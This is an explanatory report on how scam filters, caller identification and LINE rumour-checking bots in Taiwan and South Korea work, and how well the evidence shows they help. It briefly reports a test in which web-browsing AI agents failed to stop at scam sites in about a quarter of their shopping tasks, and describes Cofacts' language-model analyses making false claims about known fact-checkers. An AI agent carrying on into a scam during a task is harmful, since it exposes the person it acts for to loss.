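# What deployed scam filters and rumour checkers have achieved, and what they teach about defending against AI persuasion

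## How scam and rumour detectors work, and how to tell whether they help

A scam detector is software that tries to identify fraudulent phone calls, text messages and websites, then warns the user or blocks them. A rumour checker lets people submit a message they doubt, such as one about a miracle cure or a new traffic fine, and returns a verdict, usually with an explanation. Phone makers, telephone companies, browser developers, government agencies and volunteers run these tools.

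The simplest detectors look an item up in a blocklist, a shared list of phone numbers or web addresses already judged harmful. Lookups are fast and take little computing power, but they miss a number that a scammer began using an hour ago. Other detectors examine the content itself, using keyword rules or a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They target social-engineering scams, which work by deceiving a person. One kind is credential phishing, where a site imitates a bank or an employer to steal a password. Kaur, Horáček and colleagues note in *ReDence* (2026) that developers of automatic website defences have mostly concentrated on this kind. A fake investment platform or job offer doesn't need a password because the victim sends the money willingly, and a detector may have to go through several pages of the site before it finds anything suspicious.

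### From installation to the scammer's response

To prevent a loss, a detector must be installed and switched on, receive a usable signal, classify it correctly, and warn the person before the money or password is gone. The person must then heed the warning.

A tool stops a scam only if every step succeeds, so the success rates of the steps multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of people have a tool switched on, that it gets a usable signal in 80% of the scams they meet, that it catches 95% of those, that 80% of its warnings arrive in time and that people heed 60% of them. The tool then stops about 11% of scams. Perfect detection would raise that only to 11.5%, while getting twice as many people to switch the tool on would raise it to about 22%.

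Default settings matter a lot. Google's Scam Detection for phone calls works only on certain phones and is off until the user turns it on, according to Google's help page *Use Scam Detection*. By contrast, Bell Canada's detector for calls that display a false number rolls out automatically to customers with any Android or Apple phone, according to Telecompaper's *Bell launches AI-powered spoofed call detection service*.

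Finding scam sites can be harder than recognising them. Paudel and Stringhini (2025), in *LOKI*, observed that researchers already had highly accurate software for recognising fraudulent shops but struggled to find sites to run it on, since user reports come in slowly and after the fact. They therefore worked out which search queries tend to return scam sites. Starting from 1,663 known scam sites, they found 52,493 that nobody had reported.

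Many tools that identify scams accurately do so too late. South Korean phone companies long relied on analysing call records, traffic patterns and user reports before or after a call. GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), a case study from the mobile operators' trade association, describes how the operator LG Uplus moved the analysis into the call itself. The phone transcribes the speech, a small model classifies the conversation as it unfolds, and a sound and a pop-up interrupt the user. Warnings about scam websites can lag by days. When Kaur and colleagues tracked newly found scam sites, Chrome's built-in protection flagged 16.3% of them at first and 33.0% within seven days. The later warnings did not help people who visited on the first day.

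The last step is up to the user. According to Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, the person must notice the warning, attend to it long enough to take it in, understand it and know what to do next. An active warning interrupts whatever the person was doing, while a passive one might only change the colour of an icon. Frequent active warnings about minor hazards can lead people to ignore the serious ones too. Cranor advises leaving the person out of the decision wherever software can identify and stop the threat accurately. That favours blocking over warning. The drawback is that a person can override a mistaken warning but may never learn that a filter blocked a call from the hospital.

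Scammers respond to detectors by changing numbers, rewording their scripts or moving to a channel that has no detector, a shift known as displacement. They can also exploit the detector's mistakes. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) repeats old security lore that the time to get past a building's alarm is during the day, when false alarms have made the staff lax.

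### Where the detector runs

The place where the software runs decides what it can examine and who else gets to read it.

| Place | What the detector can examine | What other parties receive |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own phone or computer | Live speech, messages, the page on screen | Nothing, if the whole model runs on the device |
| The telephone network | Numbers, traffic patterns, the wording of ordinary texts | Nothing new: the company already carries the traffic |
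| A company's server | Whatever the app sends, such as a web address or a call transcript | That content |
| A chatbot | What users forward, or a whole group chat if the bot is a member | The same messages |

On-device detectors offer the most privacy, but in some tests they have been less accurate than those run on servers. In *One Size Fits All?*, Wang, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave language models transcripts of real phone calls in Chinese. Four large models on company servers classified 96% to 98% of the calls correctly, while models small enough for a phone classified 62% to 79% correctly. The team also tested a compromise in which software replaces names, account numbers and similar details with placeholders before the transcript goes to the server. Accuracy stayed between 94% and 98%, though the server still receives the rest of the conversation.

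Training can help small models match or beat much larger ones. Kaur and colleagues trained a pair of small models on investigations by a much larger one. The pair then scored 96% at classifying websites, while the larger model scored 82%, partly because it failed to finish 208 of its investigations. LG Uplus trained its model on police records of real scam calls and reports a score of 95%.

Some privacy worries remain even when the content stays on the phone. When Google announced its call scanning, the researchers Lukasz Olejnik and Michael Veale warned that companies or legislators could later use the same capability for surveillance. nadim.computer's *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024) replied that the worry was somewhat reasonable but that nobody had shown evidence of such a plan.

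Most of Taiwan's rumour checkers are accounts on LINE, the dominant messaging app there, and run on servers rather than on users' devices. LINE encrypts one-to-one chats so that only the two participants can read them, provided both have the feature enabled (LINE, 2025). Outside checkers cannot scan those chats, so a person who wants a message checked must forward it to the checker's account. LINE then passes the message to the account operator's server, which sends back the answer (LINE, *Messaging API overview*).

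How much privacy people lose depends on how they use the bot. Forwarding a message exposes only that message, although it may reach more people than the sender expects. Cofacts, a volunteer checker, puts new submissions into a public database. A bot in a group chat receives much more, because the operator's server gets the messages that members send there, whether or not anyone asked for a check, according to LINE's *Group chats and multi-person chats*.

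### Errors and base rates

A detector can raise a false alarm, which is a warning or block on something harmless, or it can miss a scam or falsehood. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real scams that the detector catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. To judge how far to trust a warning, a user needs a third figure, precision, which is the share of warnings that are correct. Precision depends on the base rate, which is how common scams are among everything the detector examines.

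With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

The numerator is the share of all items that are scams and trigger a warning. The denominator is that share plus the share of all items that are harmless but also trigger a warning.

In an invented example, a detector screens 10,000 calls, 50 of them scams, and catches 95% of the scams, or 47 or 48 calls. If it also flags 1% of the 9,950 harmless calls, it produces about 100 false alarms, and only about a third of its warnings are correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces the false alarms to about ten, so about five in six warnings are correct. Raising the detection rate to 100% while leaving the false-alarm rate at 1% hardly changes the share of correct warnings, which stays at about a third.

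Detectors can also raise precision by examining fewer harmless items. If 8,000 of those calls come from people in the user's contacts and the detector skips them, the same 1% false-alarm rate yields about 20 false alarms, and seven warnings in ten are correct. Google's call detector never runs on calls with contacts. Google presents this as a privacy measure, but it should also improve precision. However, the detector will miss a scammer who calls from a friend's stolen account or phone.

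Axelsson did the same arithmetic for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a million log entries a day, of which 20 came from real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless entries if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them.

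A detector that flags calls more readily catches more scams but also raises more false alarms. One small model that Wang and colleagues tested caught 98% of the scam calls, but only 57% of its warnings were correct. Another caught half the scams, and 83% of its warnings were correct. Judging from the scores, about half of the test calls were scams. Scams are a much smaller proportion of the calls an ordinary person gets, so a far smaller share of either model's warnings would be correct.

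An accuracy figure alone is therefore nearly useless. In the invented case, a detector that never warned anyone would be 99.5% accurate. Companies also use "accuracy" to mean different things. The South Korean operator KT announced 90.3% accuracy for its call detector. Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* traces that figure to 1,528 flagged calls that KT could verify. The figure is close to precision and leaves out the scams that the detector missed. KT gave no false-alarm rate, though it admitted that some ordinary calls about bills and payments had set off warnings.

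### How much each kind of evidence proves

Claims that a detector works rest on evidence that varies widely in strength. From weakest to strongest, the types of evidence are counts of blocked items, laboratory accuracy, field measurements, user studies, randomised trials and changes in losses, which are closest to what people care about.

Counts are also the most common measure. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* reports that Android protects users from over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. According to a footnote, the total covers every block and every alert for potential spam or scams, so it includes ordinary advertising and an unknown number of false alarms. Even a correct block seldom prevents a loss, because most people ignore most scam messages. If one person loses money for every 100,000 scam texts, blocking a million texts saves ten people, or fewer if the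 scammers reach the same people another way. Counts also rise when things get worse. Asia Business Daily's *KT* reported that daily spam blocks rose 150% after the phone operator KT began using AI to choose the keywords its text filter looks for. A better filter would raise the count, but so would more spam or more mistaken blocks.

Laboratory accuracy at least measures errors, but only on examples that somebody chose. Kaur and colleagues tested the same detector in the laboratory and in the field, and got very different results. In the laboratory it caught 98% of 1,551 scam sites and wrongly flagged 47 of 1,500 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. In October 2026 the team ran it on 552,809 live websites, of which a little under 1% were scams. At that rate, the laboratory figures imply that about one warning in five would be correct, but 4,042 of 4,054 were. The detector probably did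 better in the field because the team had picked harmless test sites that resembled the scams, such as real lenders to compare with fake ones, while few live sites looked anything like a scam. Laboratory figures can just as easily overstate a detector's accuracy, when the test scams are older than the ones now in use.

Scams that a detector misses are hard to count in the field. The team checked 2,000 of the sites that the detector had passed and found one scam. That suggests about 270 missed scams overall, but with only one case in the sample, the true number could be anywhere from fewer than ten to about 1,500. The detection rate in the field could therefore be above 95% or not much over 70%. Human checkers miss scams too. In a separate test, trained coders with two minutes per site recognised 37 of 60.

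AI agents that recognise a scam when asked may also fail to stop for one in the middle of a task. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested agents that browse the web and make purchases on a person's behalf. They identified 97% of scam sites when asked directly, but stopped and reported a suspicious site in only 75% of the episodes where they had a task to finish. The instructions differed between the two tests, so inattention may not explain the whole gap. Still, adding one line to tell the agents that some websites may be scams raised detection by 25 percentage points.

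User studies test warnings on people. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) found that people became more suspicious, and stayed so, when a model followed a scam conversation and commented on it. Suspicion is a step towards keeping one's money, but study participants know that theirs is not at risk. Surveys are even weaker evidence. Farafonova, Pastor Nieto and Pareek (2025), in *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe*, cite a survey by Google and the polling firm YouGov in which Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report a week without scam texts. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and scammers may target them differently.

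A randomised trial removes that difficulty. Researchers give the detector to people chosen at random, so any other differences between the two groups are due to chance, and then compare what happens to each group. The trial must be large because few people lose money to a scam in any one year. If one person in 200 loses money and a detector prevents a fifth of those losses, a trial needs roughly 70,000 people in each group for a good chance of seeing the effect. Smaller trials have to measure something more common, such as clicks or beliefs.

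Losses are the outcome that matters, but a change in losses is weak evidence of a detector's effect without a comparison group, because losses also depend on how many scammers there are, what methods they use and how willing victims are to report. KT estimated that its call detector prevented about 71 billion won of losses in the first half of 2025, according to Financial News' *Detecting Altered Voices with AI* (2025). South Koreans lost 642.1 billion won to voice phishing in those six months, compared with 854.5 billion in all of 2024, according to police figures in GSMA's *LG Uplus*. KT's estimate could still be right, because losses might have risen even faster without the detector. Testing the estimate would require loss figures for similar customers with and without the service, which the announcement, as Financial News reported it, did not include.

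## Rumour-checking chatbots on LINE in Taiwan

LINE has about 22 million users in Taiwan, nearly the whole population, according to LY Corporation's *How Accurate Is This Information?*, an interview with the staff who run LINE's own rumour checker. Several organisations run rumour checkers that users can add as contacts.

The oldest of them, MyGoPen, dates from 2015, and its name resembles the Taiwanese for "don't be fooled". Its founder, Charles Yeh, told the Taipei Times in 2022 that he had wanted to stop his mother-in-law from repeating false claims about cancer-causing foods and government policies that didn't exist. MyGoPen is now a company. Cofacts went online in 2017 and still relies on volunteers. It came out of g0v, a Taiwanese community that builds software for public causes. The Taiwan FactCheck Center, a non-profit with a staff of journalists, opened in 2018. Late that year the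 programmer Carol Hsu created a bot for group chats, Auntie Meiyu, to help friends and family. LINE launched its own LINE Fact Checker in July 2019.

### A message's path through Cofacts

Cofacts' founders first tried to do without human checkers by connecting their bot to Google Search. The search results were even less reliable than the messages the founders hoped to correct, so they recruited volunteers, whom they call editors. *Checking Facts by a Bot*, a study by an anthropologist who attended the group's meetings, follows one message through the system.

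The message, from a group of friends, warned that cannabis would become legal in California the next day, that shops were mixing it into sweets labelled "THC", and that anyone who took such sweets to Singapore could face execution. The anthropologist forwarded it to Cofacts. The bot searched its database of earlier submissions and offered two similar messages, plus a button for "no match". The closer one was almost identical but was about Canada. Two volunteers had answered it, one marking it as misinformation and the other as unrelated to fact-checking. The misinformation reply had 169 approving votes and four disapproving. It explained that Canadian shops needed a licence to sell cannabis and that ordinary supermarkets did not stock food containing it, and it gave a link.

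The bot attributed the text to "a kind person" and endorsed neither reply. It advised reading all the replies before deciding, and suggested forwarding the answer to the chat where the rumour had appeared. The anthropologist still had to judge whether an answer about Canada settled a claim about California. Such near matches are common because people edit rumours as they pass them on.

If nothing matches, the user can submit the message to Cofacts' public website, where anyone with an account can answer it. The bot can then notify the people who submitted it, as co-founder Billion Lee explains in *The Bot Fighting Disinformation*. To answer, a volunteer chooses one of four labels, writes a short explanation and adds references. The anthropologist's first answer, about a video that supposedly showed Korean restaurants making vegetables out of chemicals, took about 20 minutes. A search found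 the same footage in a news item about the plastic food models that Japanese restaurants display. At that meeting, in November 2017, the volunteers competed for a box of fried chicken and answered 123 rumours in an afternoon.

The four labels are "contains true information", "contains misinformation", "contains personal opinion" and "not related to fact-checking". Cofacts added the opinion label in August 2017 because many messages, such as arguments about same-sex marriage, made no factual claim to debunk. These messages stayed in the queue and discouraged each new volunteer who saw them. A volunteer who uses this label links to other viewpoints instead of evidence.

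Volunteers apply the labels differently. On the Cofacts page *LINE要付費了?* ("Will LINE start charging?"), one volunteer marked a news report about LINE's new paid membership as true. On a second Cofacts page, another volunteer marked a similar report as personal perspective and explained that LINE's basic functions would stay free. Both explanations are useful, but users who read only the labels would get different impressions of much the same news.

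Cofacts does not vet its volunteers or hold them to a fixed standard, as Chen notes in *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management* (2026). It relies on readers to vote good replies up and contest bad ones. *Checking Facts by a Bot* reports two early tests. In 2019 somebody posted spam replies under a hoax, and readers eventually voted a better answer above them. In 2020 the team removed a reply that swore at users, then published a procedure for removals. Neither case involved an organised group passing off false answers as checks, which would be much harder to deal with. The founders acknowledged in 2018 that they had no solution to that problem.

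A small volunteer project can also break without anyone noticing. Cofacts uses software to transcribe images and videos so that it can match them with earlier submissions. According to g0v's *#cofacts* (2026), the log of the project's chat channel, the software produced no transcripts from early January 2026, and a developer thought matching had probably failed too. The developer raised the problem on 18 January and fixed it within the hour. The developer had accidentally renamed some settings while copying them from one file to another.

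### Professional checks and a bot that speaks unprompted

MyGoPen's bot works similarly but searches the company's own articles. If it finds nothing, it directs the user to a member of staff, according to instructions reproduced on a Cofacts page. MyGoPen warns on the staff account that replies take longer because people do the work by hand. Its checkers use reverse image search to trace where a picture first appeared. For videos, they use software to extract still frames and search for those too.

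The Taiwan FactCheck Center publishes longer investigations. In 2022 a video spread of a teacher swearing in Taiwanese, with a caption blaming the government for vulgar teaching material. The Center established that the class was at a university, which chooses its own material, and that the professor was reading aloud from a short story. It also asked a literature professor about the passage. The Taipei Times reported that some commenters replied that the criticism was therefore justified, while others said they would never believe the Center because of its supposed affiliations. Both the Center and MyGoPen are certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, which bars them from taking government money.

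LINE Fact Checker relies on its partners to check claims. It compares each submission with their work and returns a verdict of fake, true or partially true. The partners include the Center, MyGoPen, a science information service and the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet. Cofacts is also a partner, so some of the answers come from volunteers. LINE's software filters out questions that the partners have already answered and rumours that return every year, such as those about summer electricity bills, so that the partners receive only new material. The software has read text in images since April 2023 and transcribed audio since June 2024.

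Partnering with a government body may affect how people respond. *Fact Checking Chatbot* (Lim, 2024) found, in an experiment with 527 Singapore residents, that people who reported high trust in the government tended to follow the tool less when the government endorsed it.

A forwarding bot can help only when somebody already has doubts, because a person who believes that lemon juice cures cancer has no reason to ask. Auntie Meiyu joins the group chat and posts a correction for everyone to see, but only when someone posts a message that it recognises as questionable. According to its website, the bot takes its fact-checks from MyGoPen. Users can also ask it privately about a phone number or a LINE account, which it looks up in records from the police and from Gogolook, the Taiwanese maker of the caller-identification app Whoscall. Gogolook has been its partner since 2020.

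False alarms are a bigger problem for a bot that speaks unprompted, because a smaller share of the messages it checks are misinformation. People send Cofacts messages they already suspect, and 44.9% of the volunteers' replies label the message as misinformation, whereas most of what people post in a family group is harmless. Auntie Meiyu's mistakes are also more embarrassing, because the whole family sees them.

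Lee and Fussell (2025) drew on 27 interviews about Auntie Meiyu. People had adopted the bot to protect their relatives but disliked its robotic manner and its errors. Interviews like these can show why a family keeps or removes a bot, but not how often the bot is wrong.

Cofacts' volunteers also said they wanted to protect their families. One told the anthropologist that the bot let people correct their parents without hurting their feelings: "I only need to forward what the bot says." The anthropologist was less sure that this prevented conflict. Older relatives often forward health warnings as a sign of affection, and people who correct them can overlook that. Younger people also used Cofacts in political quarrels to support the side they had already taken.

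Cofacts' bot can join groups too. Lee wrote in 2022 that in groups it posts only about non-political hoaxes that volunteers have already debunked. Families may have to choose between the two bots because, according to Auntie Meiyu's website, people who cannot add the bot to a group should check whether another bot is already there and remove it.

Auntie Meiyu's website was still inviting people to add the bot in October 2025. Whether it was still running a year later is unclear.

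### How accurate and how fast the volunteers are

Zhao and Naaman (2023) made the most detailed comparison of volunteers with professionals in *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds*. They obtained Cofacts' records up to July 2021, with more than 60,000 requests and 55,000 answers, and collected 2,631 articles from MyGoPen and the Taiwan FactCheck Center. To find stories that both groups had dealt with, they used software to score how closely the characters in a Cofacts request resembled those in an article's title and summary. They kept pairs that scored above 0.6 and appeared within 45 days of each other.

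When the two sides gave clear true or false verdicts, they agreed 98.8% of the time. To reach that figure, Zhao and Naaman left out every story that professionals had checked before the request reached Cofacts, because volunteers could simply have copied the answer. That left 321 cases:

| Volunteers' verdict | Professionals said true | Professionals said false |
|---|---|---|
| True | 12 | 4 |
| False | 0 | 305 |

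The figure is high partly because so many of these stories were false. A bot that answered "false" every time would have agreed with the professionals in 309 of the 321 cases, or 96%. The volunteers did better because they also recognised all 12 true stories, but the professionals disagreed with four of their 16 "true" verdicts.

The small number of "true" verdicts is a weakness of the test. Across Cofacts, about a third of the replies that gave a true or false verdict were "true", compared with 5% of the cases in this study. The study therefore provides good evidence about the volunteers' ability to debunk false stories that professionals also debunked, but very little about how reliable they are when they call a message true. A mistaken "true" is arguably the more harmful error, because it reassures someone who had doubts.

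The four disagreements were not all clear mistakes by the volunteers. In one, about a church, both sides gave similar explanations and references but chose different labels. In another, about a haze warning, each side was right when it answered. In the third, the two sides gave conflicting answers about whether voters had to wear masks at polling stations. In the last, the volunteer confirmed that a medical technology was on the market, while MyGoPen confirmed with a hospital that it did not have the technology.

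Professional fact-checks can need clarifying too. In January 2026 a participant in Cofacts' chat channel noticed that MyGoPen had counted 359 clinics in Taichung where older people could use a benefit card, while the health bureau listed 91 that offered a discount. The participant asked whether accepting the card was different from offering the discount.

The matched pairs covered only 2.4% of the crowdsourced fact-checks, so the agreement figure is weak evidence about the other 97.6%. Some of those may have had a professional counterpart that the software missed. Two native speakers examined 100 pairs that scored below 0.6 and found that 37 were about the same story. Of 100 pairs that scored above 0.7, 98 were. Zhao and Naaman did not report a similar check for pairs between 0.6 and 0.7, although they also used those pairs.

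Better matching could not have closed most of the gap, because the professionals had published so few articles. They also chose different subjects. About 10% of Cofacts' requests about COVID-19 had a matching professional article, compared with 3% of those about fraud and 1.4% of those about commercial advertising. The study cannot show whether volunteers are less accurate on stories that no professional has covered. They may be, because they have less to consult, or they may be just as accurate if those stories are mostly simple ones, such as fake store discounts.

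Cofacts volunteers were usually faster than professionals. Among 879 matched cases that professionals had not already covered, Cofacts answered first in 754, although both sides answered on the same day in 196 of the 879. The comparison somewhat favours Cofacts because timing started when a request reached Cofacts, and the professionals may not have seen the story until later.

Cofacts also depends on professional fact-checkers for much of its speed. The median wait for a volunteer's answer was 17 minutes when a professional article already existed, and about 12 hours longer when professionals never covered the story. In about half of the matched cases with an existing article, the volunteer simply linked to it.

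Many answers came too late for someone deciding whether to forward a message that evening. About one reply in seven arrived within an hour of the request, and about 44% took more than a day, though some of those late replies were to messages that already had an answer.

Seven Taiwanese graduate students rated articles from 40 matched pairs without knowing who had written them, and judged the professionals' and volunteers' work to be similar in quality. On a five-point scale, they rated the professionals' articles slightly more persuasive (4.1 against 3.8) and more objective (4.2 against 3.8), and the volunteers' slightly clearer (4.2 against 4.0). Zhao and Naaman excluded answers that only linked to a professional article, so the volunteers' usual answers may be worse. Graduate students are also unlikely to read the articles the way the older relatives whom many volunteers hope to help would.

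Although Cofacts is crowdsourced, one account wrote about 48% of all its replies, and another eight wrote about 33%. More than 1,800 people had replied, but most did so only once. The most active account also wrote 222 of the 363 replies in the accuracy comparison, so the 98.8% largely reflects one person's work. If that person stopped, Cofacts would lose about half its output, and its accuracy could change.

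### How many people use the bots

Cofacts still had few active volunteers in 2025. About 210 people sent it roughly 250 new messages a week, and 12 editors answered them, according to figures that Chen took from its home page that April. That is about 21 messages a week per editor. At 20 minutes a reply, the anthropologist's pace as a beginner, answering them all would take each editor about seven unpaid hours a week.

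About one LINE user in 100,000 therefore sends Cofacts a new message in a given week. This understates its use, because people who forward a rumour already in the database get an answer without adding a new message. By April 2021 almost 180,000 people had used the bot and had sent it nearly 735,000 messages, including duplicates. Even so, the weekly number of new messages does not seem to have grown much. The 60,000 requests Cofacts had collected by July 2021 average about 260 a week.

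The other bots have published larger numbers, but each counts something different:

| Bot | Who does the checking | When it answers | Published use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cofacts | Volunteers | When a user forwards a message, or in a group for some known hoaxes | About 210 people a week sending new messages (April 2025) |
| MyGoPen | Company staff | When a user forwards a message | Over 41,000 queries in one month (November 2022) |
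| LINE Fact Checker | Partner organisations, including MyGoPen and Cofacts | When a user forwards a message | Over 810,000 people had submitted something by October 2024 |
| Auntie Meiyu | MyGoPen, plus police and phone-number records | Unprompted in a group, or when asked | Over 300,000 users in total (website, October 2025) |

LINE Fact Checker has the widest reach. More than 860,000 people had added it as a contact by October 2024, about 4% of LINE's users in Taiwan. That total accumulated over five years and includes people who asked one question during the pandemic and never returned. At the height of COVID-19, more than 10,000 people used it in one day. MyGoPen's 41,000 queries also came in a busy month, since Taiwan held local elections that November.

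In a survey by the Taiwan FactCheck Center in early 2022, 57.2% of respondents said they had never consulted a fact-checker, although 60.6% expressed confidence in Taiwan's fact-checking groups. Yeh thought the true share of non-users was higher, because many visitors to MyGoPen's stand at a technology fair had never heard of fact-checkers. These figures are more than four years old, and use may have grown since.

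Users can forward a check to people who did not ask for it, but corrections spread less readily than rumours. MyGoPen's project manager, Robin Lee, guessed that one person might pass a false story to ten others, and a correction to two or three. Other bots extend Cofacts' reach by drawing on its open database. Billion Lee estimated in 2022 that together the bots could send Cofacts' replies to more than a million people, though fewer would actually have received a correction.

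LINE credits its service with improving public awareness of false news, citing a survey by the polling firm Ipsos in which awareness rose from 37% in 2019 to 41% in 2021. This four-point rise is weak evidence that the service helped, because the pandemic and constant news coverage of false cures during those years could also have raised awareness.

### Automated analysis of unchecked messages

Cofacts has so few editors that some messages wait a long time for an answer. One message about LINE's new time limit for unsending messages still had no reply 57 days after a user first submitted it, according to Cofacts. In the meantime, Cofacts shows readers an analysis written by a language model, which it labels as preliminary and meant to give them some ideas before a person checks the message.

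In a 2024 test, a reporter at the Taiwan FactCheck Center sent the bot a claim that Russia had sunk a troop ship and drowned more than 7,000 NATO soldiers (何, 2024, *【Global Fact 11】生成式AI助力 打造更強查證聊天機器人*). No volunteer had checked the claim, but the AI analysis raised fairly specific doubts about its source, plausibility and misuse of tags, any of which might make a reader hesitate.

Several analyses from 2026 are much less helpful. In February LINE announced that from 27 April users in Taiwan would no longer be able to upload videos to Notes, a feature for saving material in a chat. People sent Cofacts many versions of the news. A volunteer found the announcement on LINE's website and marked one version as true, then gave the same answer to others. The remaining versions had only the AI analysis. For one, a screenshot of an AI-written summary, the analysis advised readers to check whether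 the source was reliable and whether LINE had made an announcement. The advice was sensible, but readers had come to Cofacts to find that out. For another, the analysis repeated the date and the suggestion to back up videos, without addressing whether the news was true.

The model also missed an error that a careful reader could have caught. A short version of the message on Cofacts said that LINE users would not be able to upload videos at all, but the real change affected only Notes. The model's analysis suggested checking the source and, if the message was true, considering other ways to share videos. A volunteer's answer to one of the fuller versions would have cleared up the confusion. That answer did not appear on the short version's page, though someone who forwarded the short version to the bot might still have received the answer as a near match.

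Sometimes the analysis was specific and wrong. In response to the submitted message that gives Cofacts' *這個是MyGoPen麥擱騙 真人客服傳的!(big smile)* its title ("This one was sent by MyGoPen's human support staff!"), the model warned that MyGoPen might be a pun or a spoof rather than a real product or company. MyGoPen is one of Taiwan's best-known fact-checkers. When a user submitted the address of Cofacts' own website, the model advised readers to be sceptical of Cofacts and questioned whether it had enough professional expertise.

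Transcription errors can make matters worse. The transcript of one audio file on Cofacts consists of the software's instructions for transcribing audio. The AI analysis did not point this out, and instead warned readers about a date and several stock phrases, none of which appear in the transcript.

These few pages cannot establish how often the AI's analysis helps, but they suggest that the AI needs access to evidence. The volunteer settled the question about Notes by finding one page on LINE's website, which a model with web search could also have done. Until the AI can look things up, readers who see only its general cautions may become as suspicious of true announcements as of false ones. According to Chen, Cofacts' volunteers have been discussing and developing a separate tool, cofacts.ai.

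## Caller identification and scam-website blocking in Taiwan

People have to doubt a message before they forward it to Cofacts or MyGoPen. Caller identification doesn't require that suspicion, because a label appears while the phone is still ringing. Taiwan's best-known app for this is Gogolook's Whoscall.

### How Whoscall labels a call

Whoscall checks incoming calls against a database of phone numbers and shows any information it has, such as a business name or a scam warning. Users contribute by reporting numbers that have called them. The database holds more than 2.6 billion numbers, according to 黃, a reporter who covers the company. Most presumably belong to ordinary people and businesses, and labels for those are useful too, since someone who sees a courier's name can answer with some confidence.

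Like any blocklist, Whoscall's database misses new numbers, and some users may assume a call is safe if no warning appears. Whoscall can also flag a harmless person whose number used to belong to a scammer. If a scammer makes a call display a bank's real number, Whoscall may label the call as coming from the bank.

Whoscall's basic caller identification is free, and Gogolook sells a premium subscription. The app's "Check" feature lets users enter a number or web address, or upload a screenshot or a photo of a paper flyer, and AI software rates the risk, according to a joint release by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, or GASA (2026), and Whoscall. In October 2026 Chunghwa Telecom launched a free competing app that identifies callers, filters texts and blocks risky websites, according to 三立新聞網's *中華電信推「防詐守衛」 免費下載升級AI防詐* (2026).

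Whoscall has nearly ten million users, according to Gogolook's chairman, Cheng Sheng-Feng, in *Real-Time Website Alerts Go Live!*, an August 2026 announcement from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. That is a little under half as many as LINE has in Taiwan, but the figure may include people who installed the app years ago and no longer use it.

No independent test of Whoscall's labels seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many scam calls it misses or how often it labels a harmless caller as a scammer. Its maker, Gogolook, recorded about 25 million scam calls and texts in Taiwan in 2025, down 37% from the year before, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Gogolook credited government policy and cooperation with businesses for the drop. The count would also fall if fewer people used the app, the app recognised fewer scams, or scammers switched to channels it doesn't cover.

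### From a public report to a blocked website

People can report scams by phoning 165, the police anti-fraud line, or through the Fraudbuster Web, a website that the digital ministry set up in 2024 and runs. A press release from the phone company Taiwan Mobile, 蕃新聞's *從主動巡網到即時示警 台灣大串聯政府用AI揪出詐騙風險* (2026), describes how reports to the website are handled. The ministry and the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a government-backed laboratory, compile the reports. Taiwan Mobile's software rates the risk of each and sends the result back. The responsible authority then decides whether the reported site is fraudulent, and if it is, the government can order it blocked.

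The block works through the domain name system, which matches website names to numerical addresses. When someone opens a website, their device looks up its address on a server, usually their internet provider's. The Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages Taiwan's domain names, distributes a list of names whose real addresses the providers' servers should withhold. Without the address, the browser can't reach the site.

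A block of this kind protects people who have never heard of it, because they don't have to install anything or heed a warning. Those are two of the steps at which other detectors lose most of their effect. Blocking still has to be fast, because a reported site may be back under a new name the same day. Some fake shops change their web address within hours, according to *【防詐新規】數發部聯手5業者，封鎖前先警示* (張, 2026), a column by an e-commerce consultant.

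The ministry received 3,133 reports in the busiest month of 2024, according to 張. It received 17,326 in the busiest month of 2025 and 33,201 in May 2026. The ministry takes the rise as a sign of public awareness, but it could equally reflect more scam sites or more people reporting the same ones. At a press conference in August, the minister, Lin Yi-Jin, honoured four people who had each reported more than 10,000 cases.

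Telephone companies publish much larger numbers, which are even harder to interpret. In a press release published by 蕃新聞 as *對抗釣魚詐騙！中華電信資安服務成功攔阻逾102億次有害連線* (2026), Chunghwa Telecom said that two of its paid filters had blocked more than 10.2 billion harmful connections between January and May 2026. One is a parental filter, and about a third of the blocks were for pornography, violence, gambling and similar material. The company reported an average of nearly 2,000 blocks per customer per month, which implies about a million customers with some 65 blocks each per day. Few households try to open 65 harmful pages a day, so much of the total probably comes from repeated attempts or from connections that apps and web pages make in the background.

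### A warning page before the formal block

Even after officials confirm that a site is fraudulent, formally blocking it can take time, depending on the complexity of the case. Until August 2026, the site could keep collecting card numbers before it was blocked. On 4 August, the digital ministry began sending confirmed addresses directly to Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan Mobile, Far EasTone, the security firm Trend Micro and Gogolook. These companies show a warning page to customers who try to open one of the sites.

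張 wrote that people need no extra software to get this protection. That holds only for those who already have one of the services involved:

| Company | Who sees the warning |
|---|---|
| Chunghwa Telecom | Customers on certain home broadband plans |
| Taiwan Mobile | Subscribers to its anti-fraud app |
| Far EasTone | Subscribers to its security service |
| Trend Micro | Subscribers to its ScamCheck app |
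| Gogolook | Whoscall users |

Whoscall probably accounts for most of the people covered. Gogolook also uses the ministry's data to check text messages and warn about risky social media pages, according to *Gogolook響應數發部防詐計畫串接網路詐騙通報資料至Whoscall* (黃, 2026).

The scheme shortens only one of the delays. Suppose a fake shop stays online for ten hours, someone reports it after two, and officials confirm the report six hours later. The warning page covers only the last two hours. If officials confirmed the report in two hours, the page would cover the last six. So for short-lived sites, faster confirmation could help as much as the new warnings do. The ministry's announcement does not give the usual time between report and confirmation.

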